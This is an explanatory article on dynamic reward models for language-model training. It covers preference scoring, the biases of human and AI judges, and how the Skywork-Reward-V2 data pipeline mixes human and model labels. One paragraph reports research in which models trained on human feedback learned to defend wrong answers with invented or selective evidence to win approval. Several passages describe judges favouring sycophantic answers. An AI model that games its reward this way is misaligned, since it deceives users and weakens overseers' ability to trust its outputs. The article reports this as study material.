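# Dynamic reward models that combine human and AI feedback to fit language models to users and tasks

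## What a reward model is and what makes one dynamic

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers use the score to train the language model, called the "policy" in this role, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score stands in for human judgement because people cannot read every answer produced during training. They judge a sample, and the reward model learns from it to predict how they would judge the rest.

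A dynamic reward model changes its standard depending on the task, the user or the time, while the usual reward model applies one fixed standard to everyone. It usually learns from both human feedback (labels, ratings, edits or reactions) and AI feedback (labels, scores or critiques that a language model supplies in place of a person).

### From comparisons to scores

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and comparing two candidates is often much easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for building reward models on comparisons. Each training example is therefore a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

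Suppose users ask an assistant how to fix a slow laptop. Answer A is three lines on restarting it, closing some browser tabs, and freeing up disk space. Answer B is a full page on finding the program at fault and dealing with it. Of the people who see both, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B.

To turn such choices into scores, the standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

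P(A beats B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r(x,A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

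Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer. If the preferred answer scores 1 point below, the loss rises to 1.31 and the correction is larger. On the laptop question, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.6, which means a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the short answer.

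The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). In a test that held out one group of contractors at a time, the reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

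A gap of 0.4 could mean that everyone slightly prefers the short answer but sometimes picks the other at random, or that 60% of people always want the short answer and 40% never do. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, and most InstructGPT comparisons had a label from only one contractor. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common fix multiplies the gap by a number for each annotator's reliability. Positive values can change the gap's size but never reverse it, so people who want detail would look like careless annotators who prefer the short answer.

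### From scores to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. A policy that can drift without limit will learn to produce answers that score well without being good, a failure known as overoptimisation.

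This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's share is proportional to its starting share times e^(reward/β). For the laptop question, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the short answer 60% of the time, which happens to match the users' preferences. But developers often set β much lower. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. At 0.05, the odds become e^8, or roughly 2,980 to 1, and almost every user gets the short answer. Even if the starting model had given the detailed answer 90% of the time, the trained policy would give the short one 99.7% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores,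 but lowering β still shifts the policy toward the higher-scoring answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". In their example, preferences are split 51% to 49%, and with no penalty the policy always gives the majority's answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this as a theorem. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias survives even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly, because it comes from how training uses the scores.

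Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that favours variety, so that the policy's proportions match the ones the reward model implies. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. This helps if the policy is meant to reflect the spread of opinion, but it does little for someone with a slow laptop. A policy that randomly gives short answers 60% of the time and detailed ones 40% of the time gives people what they want 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, which is worse than the 60% it gets by always being brief. No policy can beat 60% here without some information about who is asking. This is the case for a reward that adapts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues more generally that adaptive reward models should help where users disagree considerably.

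Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Liu and colleagues derive DPO from the same penalised objective. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so dropping the reward model does not by itself remove the problem.

### Human labels, AI labels and the two together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure of collecting human judgements, fitting a reward model to them and training a policy against that model. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text and already used the drift penalty. A year later, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* presented a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose news summaries raters preferred to human-written reference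 summaries once length was controlled for. InstructGPT then extended the method to general instructions. Its labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added AI feedback to the same pipeline so that they could train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave a language model a prompt, two answers and one of 16 written principles, and asked which answer was less harmful. They recorded its choice as a probability, so less confident choices counted for less. The name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) comes from this work.

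Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness, and call it a "hybrid human/AI" model. They note that they could have used both kinds of label for both qualities, but left human labels out of harmlessness to show what the technique could do alone. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels.

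Later work combines human and AI feedback more closely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a language model critiques pairs of answers to improve a reward model, and others in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward directly during training. AI feedback is attractive mostly because it costs less than human feedback, but it has its own biases.

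Mixing human and AI labels does not make a reward model dynamic. The reward model in *Constitutional AI* was trained on both but was static, because after training it scored responses by the same standard for every user. Conversely, some dynamic rewards use no human preferences.

### Three senses of "dynamic"

An ordinary reward model takes the prompt as an input, so its scores vary from question to question. The standard behind those scores stays fixed, because training sets the balance of brevity, accuracy and tone in the model's parameters. Researchers use "dynamic" for at least three ways of changing that standard.

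It may depend on the task. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from a set of criteria, have a language model pick the ones relevant to each query or propose new ones, and average the scores. For a question about the latest news, the criteria include whether the answer admits the limits of the model's knowledge. *PaTaRM* (2025) combines criteria common to a whole type of task with others tailored to the prompt. It uses a generative reward model, which writes out criteria or reasoning before it gives a score. For the laptop, such a system might check whether the answer warns people to back up their files before reinstalling anything, which would be irrelevant for a poem. But two users who type the same question get the same criteria, so adapting to the task alone doesn't change the 60/40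 split.

A personalised reward model addresses the split by making the score depend on the user. The score becomes r(x, A, u), where u is the user profile, which is the information the system holds about a user, such as past choices, stated wishes or a written summary. The sign of the gap can now differ between users, so the short answer can score higher for one person and lower for another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* represents each person as a weighted combination of shared features. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to write a text summary of each user's preferences.

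The standard may also change over time, so that the same answer to the same user's prompt scores differently next month. An update to the operating system can turn good laptop advice into bad advice. Over a single training run, the policy's answers also drift away from the ones people originally compared. The 2019 paper periodically retrained its reward model on fresh samples in settings where labels kept arriving. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model alongside the policy throughout, using both checks on whether each task succeeded and agreement among the reward model's repeated judgements. In a text-based game, the policy solved 51.1% of familiar kinds of task when the reward model stayed fixed and 55.6% when the reward model was trained too. On computer-use tasks the gain was much smaller, from 48.3% to 49.6%.

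Dynamic reward modelling is thus a loose label for several lines of work. It even covers *Focal Reward* (2026), which keeps both the judge model (a language model that grades the answers) and its rubric (the list of criteria it grades against) fixed. Only the criteria's weights change during training, shifting towards criteria on which the policy still has room to improve. For reinforcement learning more broadly, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and distinguishes revising a reward's parameters from letting a fixed reward vary with the situation. The distinction is useful here too, although a system can do both. A personalised reward model can be completely frozen and still give different scores for different user profiles, whereas retraining a reward every week changes the function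 itself.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

Developers can adapt an assistant with less work by adding instructions to the policy's prompt. They can add that this user likes detail, that answers to technical questions should include a backup warning, or that a new version of the operating system came out last week. These instructions correspond to the user, the task and the time, and each can change what the policy writes. But if they are given only to the policy, any given answer would still get the same reward as before.

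The difference matters once the scores are used to select answers or train the policy. Suppose the prompt asks for detail and the policy writes a full page. The fixed reward model still scores that page 0.4 below the three-line answer. Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, would tend to discard the page, and further training on those scores would train the policy to ignore the instruction. If the developer passes the same note to the reward model and the score changes with it, the reward becomes user-dependent.

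Prompting can still improve a model's answers substantially. Singla and colleagues never train the policy; they use their task-dependent reward to search for a better prompt and better worked examples to go with it. On a benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo graded from 1 to 5, this raised the untuned Mistral 7B from 2.10 to 4.06, above the 3.66 that the instruction-tuned version scored with a basic prompt. The grader was itself a language model, so AI feedback both guided the search and evaluated the result. A prompt can only convey preferences that someone has put into words, whereas a reward model can also learn from preference pairs, such as those left by a user who has never asked for detail but picks the longer answer every time.

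## What human and AI judgements each get wrong

The pooled labels cannot show whether the 60/40 split on the laptop question comes from random choices, real differences in taste, or some annotators' habit of rewarding length whether or not it helps.

Noise is random variation, so the same judge might choose differently on seeing the same pair again. Bias is a consistent preference for a feature that should not count, such as being the first answer shown. Legitimate disagreement is a difference in what people want, so each label is correct for the person who gave it. Researchers often fail to distinguish these three. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write that some annotators value detailed explanations while others favour strict refusals, and they call the result noise. That description is fair if one reward model has to serve everyone, but a personalised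 reward model is meant to learn this variation.

### A test for each

Asking the same person again tests for noise. If the 60/40 split on the laptop question were pure noise, everyone would choose the short answer 60% of the time, and a person who answered twice would repeat their choice 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the split were pure taste, everyone would repeat their choice every time. Two different people would agree 52% of the time in both cases, so agreement between annotators, the figure papers usually report, cannot separate noise from taste.

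Some of what looks like disagreement between annotators is probably inconsistency within each of them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details and one without. When ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time (74% where they had first called it much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better). If each label matches the participant's settled preference with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8, or one wrong label in five. Two people with identical tastes and this much noise in their labels would also agree only 68% of the time. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, a move to "about the same" counted as a change, and some participants may really have changed their minds.

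The developer controls much of the noise in a judge model's verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran judges five times on the same 100 examples, and 89.8% of the verdicts matched. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.89. It fell to 0.39 at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output more random.

A judge that always picks the first answer would pass the repeat test, so detecting bias requires changing something that should not matter and checking whether the label changes too. Position bias can be tested by presenting the pair in both orders, and length bias by padding one answer without adding content. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the order of answers for a panel of judge models changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Noise alone cannot explain this, because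 a judge that ignores order and picks answer A with probability q will name different winners on two tries with probability 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 50%.

The test for disagreement is whether knowing who judged a pair helps to predict the label. It only works after the other two tests, because an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer is also predictable. Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a command will erase someone's files, so a split among annotators on these means that some of them are wrong. If two judge models consistently differ on how much detail is best, the difference isn't a legitimate difference in taste, because the models stand in for people and have no use for the answer themselves.

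Few datasets keep the information needed to run this last test, and common cleaning practices remove it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) dropped one of six annotators for agreeing with the others less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Such filters can remove labels from careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as from careless ones.

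### How often people and judge models agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. More recent figures range from well below to well above that, depending on the task and how researchers count agreement. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of chat answers. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) asked people to choose the better of two research proposals. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had coded texts for some concept, and compared the seven with the highest human agreement to the seven with the lowest.

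| Task | People with people | Judge models with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | almost 80% | about 80% to 90% | *TaP* |
| Chat answers | 66.5% (kappa 0.48) | 57%, on pairs where both people agreed | Awuni and colleagues |
| Chat answers | alpha 0.47 | – | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* |
| General, science and code answers, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.89 to 0.90 | – | Wang, Zeng and colleagues |
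| Answers in languages other than English, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.86 | – | Wang, Zeng and colleagues |
| Research proposals | alpha 0.24 | – | *What Proves You Wrong* |
| Coding texts, easier studies | alpha 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* |
| Coding texts, harder studies | alpha 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* |

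Alpha can be read much like kappa. Weighted kappa penalizes large differences more than small ones, and this and the filtering together explain much of the gap between 0.90 and the figures near 0.5. Ties explain some of the rest. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between one annotator who called a tie and another who picked an answer. When both picked an answer, kappa averaged 0.68. People look even more consistent when they rate answers one at a time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, perhaps because it is easier to tell bad answers from good ones than to choose between two decent ones.

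The largest recent comparison of judge models with human labels comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert preferences, their 21 judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

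Chance agreement alone cannot explain how far kappa falls below the match rate. With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50%, so a match rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. The match rate excludes every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa probably includes these pairs and so is also lowered by failures to recognise ties.

Judge models have improved far more at spotting errors than at predicting human preferences. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched 83.2% of the human preferences in MT-Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, matched 84.9%. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%. This reverses an earlier pattern. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's labels matched human checks on 78% of open questions but only 56% of maths problems and 48%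 of multiple-choice questions, because it favoured detail and style over correctness. The plateau on MT-Bench may reflect noise in the human labels, which no judge can reliably predict.

The text-coding studies also found that models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. A low score for a judge model therefore means little unless it is compared with how much people agree with each other. Judge models can still do badly on personal questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge model that could see the user's stored details predicted the user's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than users did.

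### What judge models favour

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing AI judges each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and recording how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50%. The deviation was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had deviations above 10 points but scored above 0.95 for consistency when they repeated the same judgements.

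Position bias varies in direction as well as size. The older open-weight judges that Awuni and colleagues tested picked the first answer 78% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed with the order, compared with 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of its 908 and whichever came first in only one. Yet its deviation on MT-Bench was just 4.1 points, so a developer cannot assume that a bias measured on one task will hold on another.

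AI judges also favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. No model judged its own text, but each judge saw answers from a smaller model in its family. To separate favouritism from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared judges, checking, for example, whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. All four families showed a preference, of 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. Controlling for human labels did not shrink the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix favouritism with quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi's did not favour its own at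 all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiarity may partly cause the family effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and accounting for this cut the measured effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not call this a causal explanation. The four families date from 2024, so newer judges may differ.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length across all 21 judges (below 0.011), whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects. But longer answers may also be better or worse in other ways, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of those differences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate length and four other features. They had a language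 model exaggerate one feature of an answer, then rewrite the result without it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the human majority most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. For judges that see both images and text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than position.

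### What people favour

Human annotators seem to have little position bias. In the data from Wang, Zeng and colleagues, labels run from −3 (strongly favouring the first answer) to 3 (strongly favouring the second), and the average was −0.003. But the wording of guidelines does affect annotators. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

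*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several preference datasets in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. It is hard to tell how much of this is bias, because longer answers often contain more information. In a sample of the training data for four popular reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that people labelled some of the datasets in the collection and language models labelled others. In the rewriting experiment, which held the content roughly constant, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36). People's preference for length and polish therefore looks weaker in a controlled test than in ordinary preference data.

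Human judges find it hard to reject a wrong answer that is confident and well argued. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. Someone has to know which answer is right to detect this bias, so swapping the order of the answers would not reveal it.

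Recent research has examined agreeableness most closely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. It then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is justified, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

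Whether people reward flattery depends on whom researchers ask and how. Chatbot Arena has visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

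### Why more labels do not remove bias

If a developer estimates a preference by averaging n independent labels, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / n

More labels shrink only the second term. Suppose a judge model is biased towards longer answers and chooses the short laptop answer 45% of the time, when 60% of users would choose it. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, and the developer might reasonably hesitate. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the developer could be wrongly confident that most users prefer the long answer. Training at a low β would then give the long answer to nearly everyone.

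Adding a few human labels barely reduces the AI judge's bias. If a developer adds 1,000 labels from representative users to 99,000 from the judge, the share choosing the short answer rises from 45% to 45.15%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) warns that such mixing does not generally correct the bias and may reinforce it. Human labels are more useful for estimating the judge's error, which the developer can then subtract.

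Pooling several judge models cancels only the biases they do not share. *TaP* found that language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which is more often than people did, but this agreement may come from shared habits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its raw length, against 0.44 for people's ratings. A larger panel of such judges would repeat this mistake and make the result look more certain. Presenting answers in both orders works better against position bias, because the two orders produce errors in opposite directions. However, when the verdict changes with the order, the pair is counted as a tie, and any real preference the judge had is lost.

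Human labels are also biased when they come from an unrepresentative group, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. If every annotator worked in IT support and only 30% of IT support workers wanted the short answer, 100,000 labels would give an estimate of almost exactly 30%. The reward model would be wrong about the users even if each annotator reported their own taste carefully, consistently and honestly. Disagreement differs from both noise and bias. Collecting more labels from a representative sample gives a more precise estimate of the 60/40 split but does not shrink it.

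### When an annotator consults a model

Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers about a laptop problem, and one recommends a disk-repair command. Unsure whether the command is safe, the annotator searches the web and asks a frontier model before choosing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues encouraged web searches but prohibited language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) allowed both but forbade annotators to rely entirely on a model, and still called the result "human annotation". To save time on objective questions, they also had models mark answers as correct or incorrect before the annotators read them.

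To support this approach, they relabelled their human-verified pairs by other methods and checked how often the new labels matched the originals. People without model tools matched 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Models alone matched 75% and 63%. Models with human guidance matched 87% and 77%, and adding similar human-verified examples raised these figures to 93% and 84%. The comparison is partly circular because the original annotators could also consult models, which favours the methods that use them. Still, models plausibly help with facts, for example when an annotator can have code run instead of guessing what it does.

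Seeing an AI's suggestions can change how people judge matters of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Workers without help chose, by majority, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. All five workers labelling the same excerpt agreed 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. GPT-4's accuracy score, measured against the workers' labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

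The suggestions gave the workers a common influence, so their errors were no longer independent and averaging could not remove them. Their agreement was therefore not evidence of less noise. Some legitimate differences in interpretation probably disappeared too. Choosing between answers is a different task from labelling themes, and annotators who ask for advice may treat it more critically than those who see it unprompted. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that even when annotators corrected automatically extracted emissions figures, a factual task, those who liked AI less were more accurate because they let fewer of its errors through.

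Whether the assisted label is still human feedback therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure. If it measures whether the command is safe, the model serves as a reference work, and the person weighs the evidence and takes responsibility for the decision. The label is good if it is true, and ideally it would be the same whoever judged and whichever model they consulted. If it measures whether the user would rather have three lines or a page, the model has no special access to the answer. The label should then vary with the person but not with the model the annotator consults. To the extent that it follows the model instead, it is AI feedback, even though a human entered it.

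*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a related measure, which scores workers on the information their responses add to what a language model would have supplied. The measure suits the second kind of question better than the first, because a person who correctly confirms a model's factual answer gets no credit.

Developers may not know that an annotator used a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with a total of 250 participants and found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on the recruitment site Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Model use is even harder to detect when annotators choose between two answers than when they write one. If annotators are allowed to consult a model, developers can record their choice before and after they do. The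 first choice preserves the annotator's own taste, and any change shows where the model had an effect.

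## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Human labels cost much more than AI labels, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which pairs people should label. In a budgeting example for the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, Liu and colleagues price a human label at $0.50 and an AI label at $0.05. At those prices, a human label is worth buying only if it improves the reward model more than ten AI labels would.

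Suppose a reward model gives the short laptop answer a 60% chance of being preferred. If that estimate is based on 1,000 labels, one more will barely change it, but if it is based on five, one more could change it a lot. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in people's choices.

### Three ways to choose pairs

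Uncertainty-based selection sends people the pairs on which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. The Bradley–Terry model gives this rule some support. In that model, a label's information about the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins, so it is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. But the rule can waste money on questions like the laptop one, where people's tastes differ and the prediction will stay near 50% however many of them answer. It also misses confident mistakes. If a reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, it may give a padded answer a 95% chance of winning, and the rule won't send that pair to people to check.

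In error-based selection, the developer finds human-labelled pairs that the reward model gets wrong, then looks for similar pairs for people to label next. This can catch mistakes the reward model makes confidently, but only if the labelled set already contains mistakes of the same kind. A careless label, or a careful one from someone with unusual tastes, also looks like a reward model error, which leads the developer to use some of the labelling budget on similar pairs.

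Disagreement-based selection has several models judge each pair of responses and sends people the pairs on which the models disagree. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists this method, usually called query-by-committee, among the classic methods of active learning, the field that studies which examples to label. The method fails when the models share a bias, such as favoring longer responses, because they then agree on the pairs the bias affects, and those pairs aren't sent to people.

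Even a pair with high epistemic uncertainty may not be worth a label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, bound how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ (a term that labels cannot change) + c × √(average squared reward uncertainty where the best policy goes)

Here c depends on the problem and on how much confidence the bound requires. Labels help by reducing uncertainty about things a good policy would do, so labeling two answers that no good policy would write doesn't help. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, the method uses the current policy's estimates of what is valuable as a stand-in. The experiments used reinforcement learning with fixed datasets, not language models.

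The choice of annotator also matters, and Liu and colleagues' statistical review of RLHF treats choosing the pair and choosing the person who labels it as one design problem. They caution that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection rule with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs, which depends on how hard the particular problem is.

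### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 (July 2025) mainly uses error-based selection. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Most pairs contained text written by language models, and the existing labels were unreliable. In an early test, adding 12 million of these pairs unchecked gave almost no improvement.

For the first stage, language models described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge it. Human annotators checked some of the pairs and corrected these descriptions, producing "gold" labels. Judge models produced "silver" labels for others. The team then repeated four steps eight times:

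1. Train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find the probability p that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. Retrieve eight similar unchecked pairs if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several judge models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Combine repeated verdicts from each model, then combine the models.
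4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new AI labels to the silver set.

When the reward model gets a gold pair wrong, the search adds eight new pairs. It adds four if the model is right with 60% confidence, and one if the model is right with 90% confidence. A single human label can thus expose a weakness, guide the search for similar pairs and give the judge models an example of how to label them.

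The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human labelling. The team kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, judge models decided, again with gold examples in their prompts. A second filter used a "gold reward model" trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a pair if the label matched both the gold reward model and either the best reward model or the judges. In all, 26 million pairs remained.

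Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. If the samples are representative, people would still disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

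The human effort was small for a dataset of this size. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the total would be at most about $80,000.

The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they could not decide which option was better. This removed many of the pairs that a personalised reward model would need, perhaps including the laptop question.

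### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different parts of the pipeline removed to see which ones mattered. Filtering the data with judge models and no human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points over AI filtering without them, so human labels helped even when people did not see the new pairs.

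A separate experiment varied what the human annotators could see and use:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labelling | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written descriptions and guidance | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Each set-up used a different batch of pairs, and the batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is smaller than that, so it may not be real. Most of the benefit came from giving people guidance and tools. The experiments therefore show that people working with AI do better than AI alone, but they are much weaker evidence that unaided people do.

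The advantage of human guidance grew over eight rounds. On an early version of the data, the score was 72.2 with no filtering, 74.2 with filtering but no human guidance, and 79.0 with both. When the team also reversed and reused the rejected labels, the scores were 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it. Much of this final 8.5-point gap arose because the AI-only version was poor at identifying which labels to reverse.

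Newer AI judges might narrow this gap because they are much better at spotting objective errors, and Liu and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the pairs had objective answers. The team could not afford to run AI-only filtering at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time. Human labels probably remain more valuable on matters of taste.

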